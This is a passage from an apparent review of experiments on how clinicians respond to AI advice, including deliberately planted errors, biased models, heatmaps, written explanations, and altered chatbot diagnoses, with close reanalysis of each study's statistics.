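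The participants may also have lacked practice. According to Healthcare Dive, the team suggested that clinicians need more experience and training with explanations, and that images may be a poor way to convey what a model is doing. The survey recruited clinicians who treat respiratory failure, and the team acknowledges that others might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, are used to judging whether a mark on an X-ray is in the right place, although neither arrows nor boxes have yet been shown to help them reject wrong advice.

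*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) gives some evidence that specialists notice poor heatmaps when asked about them. Seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a model for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic", fell in the wrong places and left out relevant areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned that way. But these radiologists had been asked to judge the heatmaps, whereas Jabbour's participants were trying to diagnose a patient and also had the history, laboratory results and X-ray to look at. They may have only glanced at the heatmap.

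Some researchers suspect that explanations make a model's errors harder to catch. Abgrall and colleagues cite work in which people who used an easily understood model seemed less able to detect and correct its major mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Jabbour's results give this idea little support. Participants with heatmaps did slightly better with the biased model than those without, and the data make it unlikely that heatmaps lowered performance by more than about three points. Participants in this experiment appear to have mostly ignored or misunderstood the heatmaps rather than been persuaded by them.

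### Better explanations, or trained readers

It is fair to object that the experiment shows only the failure of one kind of explanation, among clinicians who had not been taught to read it, and the team largely agrees. Jabbour has called for explanation tools that clinicians can understand, and the paper suggests that text might work better than images. If the explanation stated in words that the score depended mainly on the patient's age, clinicians would at least not have to infer this from highlighted bones.

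Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which format would do this. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. The physicians rated a box on the image combined with a written report best for clarity, completeness, speed and practical use. Across all the kinds tested, however, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The survey was small, and the overall figure does not show whether any format was better than no explanation. But the results do show that physicians can like an explanation that does not reliably protect them.

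Training clinicians is also difficult because sound models produce strange heatmaps too. A clinician who learns to discard any prediction with colour in the wrong place will discard some good ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a bias affects 50 of 1,000 patients and always produces a strange heatmap, and that the model's heatmaps are also strange for 20% of the other 950. The clinician would then discard the predictions for 240 patients, including 190 whom the bias did not affect.

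Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each discarded prediction would have done. On Jabbour's figures for predictions alone, discarding a biased prediction avoids a loss of 11.3 points, while discarding a sound one gives up a gain of 2.9. Clinicians who followed their training perfectly would therefore benefit as long as they discarded fewer than about four sound predictions for every biased one. In the invented example the ratio is 3.8, so the training would achieve almost nothing. It would be more useful with cleaner heatmaps or if the bias were more common, though a hospital that knew its model was biased for a large share of patients would do better to stop using it.

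A test of such training would need to include sound predictions as well as biased ones, because training that only made clinicians more suspicious would look successful if the test used only biased cases. General warnings about AI may not be enough, since the video about its weaknesses made no clear difference to the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment. Teaching clinicians what a faulty heatmap looks like would be more specific and might work better.

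### Heatmaps for developers

The people who build and test a model are better placed to use heatmaps, because they can look at hundreds of them, know that shortcuts are common, and have no patient waiting. Abgrall and colleagues describe how DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps, together with other methods, to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some of the models relied on how the patient was positioned, or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. A similar inspection of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors.

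Developers can sometimes also fix the flaws they find. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers inserted artefacts, such as a timestamp, into medical images and produced models that depended heavily on them. After correction, a model relied less on the artefact and more on medically relevant parts of the image. A clinician who notices highlighted bones can only ignore that one prediction, but a developer can change the model for every patient.

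Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should concentrate on finding biased behaviour before a model reaches clinicians. Developers could find the biases in her experiment without heatmaps. If they compared the model's pneumonia scores with the true diagnoses, separately for patients under and over 80, they would see that the model reported pneumonia in nearly every older patient. This comparison works only if somebody thinks to divide the patients by age, by weight, or by how the hospital processed the X-ray, and heatmaps can suggest which division to try.

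## Wrong advice on treatment: antidepressants, intensive care and emergencies

Advice on treatment is harder to check than a diagnosis. Developers can compare a model's pneumonia scores with the true diagnoses because each patient either had pneumonia or did not. But two good psychiatrists may choose different antidepressants for the same patient, and neither will find out how the patient would have done on the other drug. In respiratory failure, the right drug follows from the diagnosis, but the diagnosis doesn't settle many other treatment decisions.

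Researchers who want to plant an error therefore need another reason for calling the advice wrong. They can have a panel of experts rate the options, or suggest something so extreme that almost any doctor would consider it unsafe. With a panel, "accuracy" means agreement with a few specialists, and a clinician who disagrees with them may have good reasons. With extreme advice, an experiment can show whether clinicians reject dangerous suggestions, but not whether they would notice subtler mistakes or whether good suggestions help them.

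### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors often find a suitable antidepressant by trial and error, and about a third of patients with major depression are not in remission after trying up to four. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how AI recommendations affect which antidepressant clinicians choose. Their participants were 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, with a median of ten years' experience prescribing antidepressants.

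Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, giving 0 for the worst choices, 0.5 for fair ones and 1 for the best. The most common rating became the drug's score. Each clinician then chose a drug in 17 cases, five without AI and 12 with a simulated recommendation. Eight recommendations were for the panel's top-rated drug and four for its lowest-rated one. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for such patients according to guidelines.

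The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without AI, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence in their choices hardly changed, so they don't seem to have noticed that they were doing worse.

These scores are surprisingly low. A clinician who always picked a drug that the panel considered fair would have scored 0.5, so by the panel's standard these clinicians often chose badly even without help. Other specialists might have rated the drugs differently, though, since all five panel members came from the northeastern United States.

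The clinicians also took little notice of the AI. They would have scored 0.667 by copying every recommendation, but they averaged 0.356, almost exactly their score without AI. Jacobs and colleagues emphasize this lack of improvement, but the result depends on how many errors they planted. With a gain *g* of 0.027 and a loss *h* of 0.058, the break-even share of wrong recommendations is 32%, close to the third that the team used. A more accurate AI might have helped slightly, though the gain from correct recommendations was small enough to be due to chance.

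Each recommendation came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature list gave four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The third kind gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

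| Explanation | Score with correct recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a feature list. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that clinicians relied on these lists more because they were short and simple. A list may also make a bad recommendation look tailored to the patient. A clinician who reads that the AI took the patient's heart disease into account may assume it did so correctly, whereas a prescribing rule is something the clinician can check the recommendation against.

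That account is plausible, but the data barely support it. Clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong advice and a feature list than with no AI, but only 0.036 lower than with wrong advice and no explanation. Each clinician saw just one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the margin of error is about 0.07. For the same reason, the prescribing rules may have protected clinicians a little or not at all.

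The team recruited through social media over two days and gave each participant a $20 gift card, so some people may have clicked through without reading the cases. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the 4% or so expected from picking at random among the 24 drugs. Those who were not familiar with it at all chose the recommended drug 34% of the time. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, to feel more confident and to be less accurate. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that experience with machine learning may affect clinicians' willingness to use it, but careless answering could also explain the low figure. Careless answers would make the effects of both right and wrong advice look smaller than they are.

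### Shifting the dose in sepsis

Experts can't settle every treatment question, either. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal. Despite decades of research, nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and doctors given the same information prescribe very different amounts.

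Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, therefore measured how far advice moved the dose, without judging whether the new dose was better. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors the records of real patients and asked what doses of fluid and vasopressor they would give over the next hour. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, a chart of the doses that similar patients had received, or a suggestion from AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of about 17,000 patients. Some of the suggestions came with an explanation. All were the model's genuine output, with no planted errors.

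The AI's suggestions changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml with an explanation, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. Vasopressor doses changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, with or without an explanation. The chart of other doctors' doses changed fluid doses by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. The team counted differences in either direction as positive, so ordinary disagreement between doctors adds to all these figures, and the AI's real influence was probably smaller.

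The explanations were unlikely to persuade anyone. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. A doctor could see from this why the model put the patient in that group, but not why those doses suit the group. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense. On average, the doctors rated the explanations about two out of five for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained suggestions more closely.

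### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

The same researchers then deliberately showed doctors some doses extreme enough to be called unsafe, even though nobody knows the ideal dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, describe a simulated ward round by 38 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor prescribed doses, saw an AI's suggestion on a large screen, and could then revise the prescription. Four of the suggestions were safe and two were not. One unsafe suggestion was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure. When the team tried out the cases on other doctors, 93% of those doctors'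 judgments agreed with the safe and unsafe labels.

After each suggestion, the team asked the doctor whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the suggested dose automatically. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure for unsafe suggestions, 92%, because it also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but asking for help doesn't mean that the doctor had noticed it. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, so the unsafe doses did prompt some extra requests. The 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the 29% for safe advice, because neither includes requests for help. At that rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe suggestions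 would have gone ahead unless someone else intervened.

The doctors still did much better than the radiologists in Gaube's first experiment, who caught half of the wrong diagnoses. There are several likely reasons. The planted doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors had also just written down their own doses, so they could see how far the AI's were from theirs. And the team asked them whether the AI's dose should be stopped, a question few clinical programs include.

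A doctor who rejects an unsafe dose may still be influenced by it and prescribe more than before. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had first prescribed, so moving even a small fraction of the way towards them could mean a large change in dose. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice on the weight of advice, the relative measure that Küper's team used.

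Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped about as many unsafe suggestions as their seniors, but they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. This is reassuring if a senior doctor is available, but less so on a night shift when there is nobody to ask.

For one of the two unsafe suggestions, the nurse also followed a script to try up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, but the possibility matters because doctors there seldom consider an AI's advice on their own.

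### Where the doctors looked

The AI's screen also displayed four explanations of each suggestion. They showed how much better the model rated its dose than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, and which data and past patients had most influenced the suggestion. If doctors use explanations to investigate suspicious advice, they should look at them more when the dose is unsafe.

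Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with glasses that recorded where the doctors looked. The glasses gave usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. Those doctors' eyes fixed on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Their eyes fixed on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

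The team concludes that doctors gave the extra attention almost entirely to the suggested dose, but the data leave some room for doubt. If 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, as the paper's wording suggests, the explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. With only 19 doctors, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of that size. It found no clear evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but this does not show that they ignored them. Doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more.

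For each patient, the team showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe dose, so even a doctor who studied them carefully would not have found the error in them. This kept the two conditions comparable. However, the experiment therefore tested whether suspicious doctors look at explanations, not whether a good explanation helps them.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one, which is another reason not to choose explanations by clinicians' preferences.

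### Police or medical help

Biased advice, unlike an extreme dose, can look reasonable in every single case. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, studied such advice with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The team told them to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. Sending the police to a man who is not violent can endanger him, and sending only medical staff to a violent man can endanger the staff.

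The experiment did not need a right answer for each call. The team randomly varied whether the man in each summary was white or African-American, and whether he was Muslim or his religion was unstated, so participants read about the same emergency with only these details changed. If they called the police more often for one group, the emergency itself could not be the reason.

Participants without AI showed no significant bias, but the summaries stated the man's race openly. A hint such as a name or an accent might have revealed prejudices that participants kept in check here.

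Other participants received advice from an AI that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. To create the bias, the team trained GPT-2, an early LLM, on just 2,000 short example sentences. When the biased AI directly recommended whom to call, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men of unstated religion. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 40% of African-American men.

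The ratios for non-experts were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72. Clinical training did not appear to protect participants from the wrong advice, although the decision depended less on medical knowledge than reading an X-ray does.

### Why the flag had less influence

Adam and colleagues also presented the same output as flags rather than recommendations. The AI flagged a call for a risk of violence when it would otherwise have recommended the police, and showed no flag when it would have recommended medical help. Given the instructions, a flag should have led to the same decision as a recommendation to call the police. But participants who saw the biased AI's flags showed no significant racial or religious bias.

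The next table shows how strongly participants followed the AI when it suggested calling the police. Each number is the odds ratio for calling the police after that suggestion, so 1 means the AI had no influence.

| | Direct recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased AI | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased AI | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased AI | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased AI | 3.82 | 0.99 |

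Adam and colleagues think that the flag left people room to use their own judgment. People can simply agree with a recommendation to call the police, but if the model only flags a risk of violence, they still have to decide whether the man seems violent and whether the risk justifies the call. To decide, they have to go back to the summary, which was the same whatever the man's race or religion.

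The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and part of the difference could come from how visible the advice was. In one format, a recommendation for medical help appeared on the screen. The equivalent in the other format was a missing flag, which participants may not have read as advice. Showing some participants an explicit message that the AI had found no risk of violence would separate the two effects.

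The flag also weakened the unbiased AI's influence. Non-experts did not significantly follow either AI's flags, so they seem to have avoided the biased AI's influence by mostly ignoring the flags. Clinicians followed the unbiased AI's flags but not the biased AI's, which would be more useful if they could really tell the two apart. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased AI unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

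Other experiments cast doubt on whether descriptive advice is generally safe. Dusunceli Atman's team showed radiology residents wrong cancer risks, and Jabbour's experiment showed clinicians biased disease scores. Both kinds of advice were descriptive, and both misled clinicians badly. A flag may influence people less when they can easily judge the case from a short summary than when the AI's number seems to contain information they could not have worked out themselves.

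### Sound doses with scrambled explanations

The intensive-care simulation changed the dose but kept the explanations the same. A small test in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead left the AI's insulin doses unaltered and planted the error in the explanation.

The test was part of a study with eight clinicians, four of them juniors with one to three years' experience. In the main part, they chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and the team compared these with doses set by three specialists. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered that dose. The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was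 not. All the clinicians went through the three conditions in the same order, with the same patients and at least a week between conditions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

He and colleagues scrambled the explanations in ten cases by shuffling the factors and their supposed effects, so high blood sugar might appear as a reason to lower the insulin dose. Experts checked that none of the resulting explanations made medical sense, and the clinicians did not know anything was wrong. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially among junior clinicians.

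The eight clinicians made at most 80 decisions across the ten cases, and juniors made at most 40 of those, so this result needs to be repeated on a larger scale. The team also measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so some of the drop may have come from clinicians who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and sensibly became less sure of their dose.

Unlike the other experiments, the test still offers evidence on whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people followed an AI's advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. If clinicians also took any explanation as a sign of quality, the scrambled versions should have worked as well as the sound ones. The juniors' results suggest that they paid attention to the content. But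 since the doses were unaltered, this attention may have led them away from good advice.

Neither experiment shows whether a good explanation would help clinicians reject a bad dose. Nagendran and colleagues suggest testing this in an experiment with six conditions, in which doctors would see safe and unsafe advice, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

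## Diagnosis with a chatbot whose answers were altered

Most of the tools in these experiments gave clinicians a label, a score or a dose. A chatbot can write several paragraphs about a patient, including a likely diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the tests to order next. The text reads just as fluently when part of it is wrong. Doctors can also choose not to use a chatbot when they feel sure of a diagnosis.

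Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, led a trial that planted errors in a chatbot's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in the journal NEJM AI. The 44 participants were qualified physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. These doctors had both training and free choice, so they should have been fairly safe if those things protect doctors from a chatbot's mistakes.

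### Six patients and three altered answers

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients described in vignettes, either in person or over a video call. For each patient, they could use conventional reference sources and read or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with planted errors for three of the six patients. The vignettes came in random order to make the pattern of errors harder to detect.

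The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. A later copy, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls them hallucinations, the usual term for falsehoods made up by an LLM. An earlier registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), suggests that the LLM itself generated the flawed text, in which case the errors would have matched the style of the surrounding text. These descriptions could cover anything from a wrong diagnosis to a missing test. But physicians who received the altered recommendations named the wrong diagnosis more often, so at least some of the errors must have led physicians away from the correct one.

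According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Most were therefore exposed to its mistakes, even though consulting it was optional. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, which diluted the measured effect.

### How the answers were scored

For each patient, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The registration assigns one point for each plausible diagnosis, correct finding and correct next step, plus 18 points for the best top diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable alternative. If physicians gave one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum was 30 points, and the top diagnosis was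 worth 60% of the score.

Under the scoring the team registered in April 2025, the top diagnosis earned at most two points, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The new weights were in place while the trial was still recruiting, so the team can't have picked them after seeing the full results. But the new weights make the score more sensitive to a wrong diagnosis.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
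|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences, which come from the team's statistical model, are noticeably larger than the raw ones, perhaps because two groups of only 22 physicians can easily differ by chance. Both adjusted differences were statistically significant, but the sample was small. Even if every answer counted as independent, the raw difference in reasoning scores would have a margin of error of about six points.

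The figures for the top diagnosis are average marks, but they can be read as the share of correct diagnoses because the markers can't have given many half marks. The spread of the marks is almost exactly what it would be if every answer had been marked either right or wrong.

The top diagnosis accounts for 60% of the marks, so the averages imply that the other parts of the score fell by only about 7 points. Under the April weights, the raw difference in reasoning scores would have been around 8 points instead of 11.6. The new weights are defensible, since a wrong diagnosis usually matters more to a patient than a missing piece of evidence. But a "reasoning score" that depends mostly on the final diagnosis measures reasoning less directly than its name suggests.

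### What the averages imply for the altered answers

Both groups received sound advice on three of the six vignettes. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the whole difference between the groups came from the other three, where it must have been twice the average across all six. The adjusted loss on the altered vignettes would then be 28 points on the reasoning score and about 37 on the top diagnosis. Physicians given the wrong advice would have gotten the top diagnosis right 54% of the time, or 62% using the raw difference, compared with about 90% otherwise.

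The spread of the reasoning scores gives a partial check on this. The standard deviation was 19.7 points in the group given error-free advice and 30.5 in the group whose advice included errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered vignettes, its scores on the altered ones must have averaged about 62%, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, a spread that wide means some answers were nearly perfect and others very poor, as we would expect if physicians either caught the error or adopted a wrong diagnosis and lost most of the marks.

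The check doesn't rule out that the errors also affected physicians' performance on the unaltered vignettes. A physician who noticed a mistake might have distrusted the next recommendation, even if it was sound, or used up time checking it. In that case, doubling the average overstates the loss on the altered vignettes.

The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger still. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were unaffected, and the others consulted it for every patient, reading an altered recommendation would have lowered accuracy on the top diagnosis by about 37 / 0.7, or 52 percentage points. Using the raw difference gives 41 points. Readers of an altered recommendation would have reached the right diagnosis between 38% and 49% of the time. These rough figures also assume that physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT were about as good at diagnosis as those who did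 not.

### Lost help or added harm

The abstract of Qazi's talk *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes the 14-point fall as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no unassisted physicians. It compared a group given sound advice throughout with one given wrong advice half the time, so the 28-point loss on the altered vignettes is the benefit of correct advice plus the harm of wrong advice (*g* + *h*).

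Most of the difference could come from the benefit of sound advice. The same group had already run a trial with a no-AI comparison, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which 58 physicians trained to use LLMs diagnosed up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Physicians with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If ChatGPT's sound recommendations helped just as much in the later trial, the benefit *g* was 27.5 points and the harm *h* was only half a point, so wrong advice left physicians about where they would have been without any AI.

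That is probably too favourable to the chatbot. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, compared with 71.4% in the earlier one, so the vignettes may have been easier or the marking different. With easier vignettes, unaided physicians would also have scored higher and had less to gain from good advice. If they had scored 75%, for example, good advice would have added about 10 points and wrong advice would have taken away about 18.

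Under the first assumption, the tool could be wrong almost every time before physicians did worse than they would without it, while under the second, it would lower the average score if more than about 35% of its recommendations were wrong. Neither figure is reliable enough for a hospital to use. A third group working without AI would have removed the need for either assumption.

A group without AI would also have shown how many doctors make the chatbot's mistake on their own, as some of Tsai's residents made the ECG machine's. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI whose errors were not planted suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations. When the AI was wrong and physicians could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI was wrong but its suggestion was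 hidden, their first diagnosis still matched the error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Coincidences of this kind should be less common with planted errors, which need not fall on hard cases. In Qazi's trial, physicians with error-free advice got the top diagnosis right nine times in ten, so the cases were not especially confusing once the chatbot had pointed to the answer. We can't tell from the trial how often they would have found it alone.

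### What the training can be credited with

All the participants in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of AI training, and many were still misled, so that much training is not enough to make physicians safe with a faulty chatbot. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost more than the participants' 28 points on the altered vignettes, or they might have lost fewer because they were less inclined to consult ChatGPT or believe it. People who sign up for 20 hours of AI training may also be keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

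The earlier trial doesn't fill this gap, although accounts of it make it sound as if it does. In the abstract, Qazi attributes the 27.5-point gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention". But physicians in both groups had received the training, and the groups differed only in access to GPT-4o. The gain is therefore the benefit of access to the model among trained physicians. The trial doesn't show how much of that benefit, if any, came from the training.

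LUMS reports that the course in the earlier trial covered how to recognize AI errors, and that physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. On average, however, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They were already failing to make full use of good advice, so a course that taught them only to be more suspicious could have widened this gap.

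To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random, then give trained and untrained physicians the same mix of sound and altered recommendations. A later study from Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead tests warnings displayed with each recommendation.

Clinical experience might protect physicians from the errors better than a course does, but this trial was too small to show it. The team planned for 25 physicians per group, enough to detect an average difference of 8 points between groups. If half of each group were senior doctors, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference in how the errors affected juniors and seniors only if that difference were at least about 16 points.

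### Nurses who saw every mistake

Besides telling clinicians in training that an AI can be wrong, researchers can show them its mistakes as they work. Choudhury and colleagues did this in their pilot experiment, using GPT-4 to draft 21 primary-care cases and the accompanying advice. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right. They gained ten points for accepting sound advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost ten for doing the opposite. The participants, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

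The first four recommendations were sound and the fifth was wrong. Only 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted that first error, though they had not yet seen the AI make a mistake. Participants accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed. The later errors may have been harder to spot, so feedback may still have helped, but repeated evidence that the AI was unreliable did not lead participants to reject most of its errors.

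Physicians also failed to learn from feedback in a quite different task. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine, when in fact they all responded equally. The physicians gave the medicine to one patient after another and saw what happened, but kept trusting the AI's categories. In the second experiment the medicine did not work for anyone, and the physicians did not notice this either. The physicians had to work out the AI's error from a series of outcomes, whereas Choudhury's participants were told about each error directly.

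Choudhury's participants did use judgment, though, accepting 84% of the sound recommendations but 50% of the wrong ones. They made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case. When they failed to record a response in time, which happened 50 times, the team counted it as a rejection. Excluding these cases, participants accepted 87% of the sound advice and 52% of the wrong advice.

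The results are weak evidence of how often doctors would accept such errors. Nurses do not ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care, and some may have had no alternative diagnosis in mind. The team recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their professions. The cases were based on a 2010 textbook, and only one physician reviewed them.

### Low trust and high acceptance

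Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They did this after accepting or rejecting the recommendation but before learning whether it was right. The 0.8-point drop in trust for wrong recommendations refers to the average of these three ratings. Choudhury and colleagues see a possible mismatch between that drop and how often participants accepted the errors.

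The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because lower trust in wrong advice did not amount to outright distrust. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience judging one of the easier cases, the team's model predicts a rating of about 4.8 for sound advice and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for wrong advice. People who are on average undecided about a recommendation can be expected to accept it about half the time.

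The points also encouraged participants to accept advice they doubted. A correct decision earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so it made sense to accept any recommendation that seemed more likely right than wrong. In a clinic, a wrong treatment can do far more harm than a delay to ask a colleague, so clinicians ought to be more certain before they accept advice. Participants could not ask for help, order a test or accept part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues note that intensive-care clinicians in another study often accepted some parts of an AI's advice and rejected others.

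Participants' decisions separated right from wrong advice better than their ratings did. Given how widely the ratings varied, a difference of 0.8 points between sound and wrong advice means that participants would have accepted about 66% of the sound advice and 50% of the wrong advice if they had followed every recommendation they rated above the middle of the scale. They actually accepted 84% of the sound advice. Stated trust was therefore an imprecise measure of reliance, as it was among Küper's dermatologists.

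These averages could include two kinds of participant who accepted errors. Some may have recognized an error and accepted it anyway, perhaps because they had no better answer. Others may have found the recommendation entirely convincing and rated it highly, while the low ratings came from participants who spotted the error and rejected it. Only the first group would have acted against their own judgment, and a hospital would need to help the two groups differently. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether anyone noticed an error before accepting it. Counting how often participants accepted a recommendation they had rated below four would be a first step, though even this would be uncertain because they gave both answers on the same screen and could adjust one to fit the other.

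Wrong advice lowered trust by 0.7 points more among participants with more than ten years' experience than among the rest. It lowered trust by 0.3 points less on cases that participants found harder, where they presumably most needed to notice an error. The team treats both results as exploratory. Both concern only trust and don't show whether experienced participants also accepted fewer of the errors, which matters more for patients.

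## Explanations and citations written by language models

Qazi's trial varied whether the chatbot's recommendations were right, but not the justifications for them. A doctor can check an LLM's written reasons. For example, a radiologist who reads that a lump is probably a tumour because its edge is irregular can look at the edge again. If the LLM cites a guideline, the doctor can read the passage. Explanations and citations should both make errors easier to catch, unless they are as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones.

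Studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether LLM explanations help clinicians. Radiologists in one experiment did best when the LLM explained its reasoning step by step, while primary care physicians in another did best without any explanation. Dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when an LLM's citations appeared to support a wrong one.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

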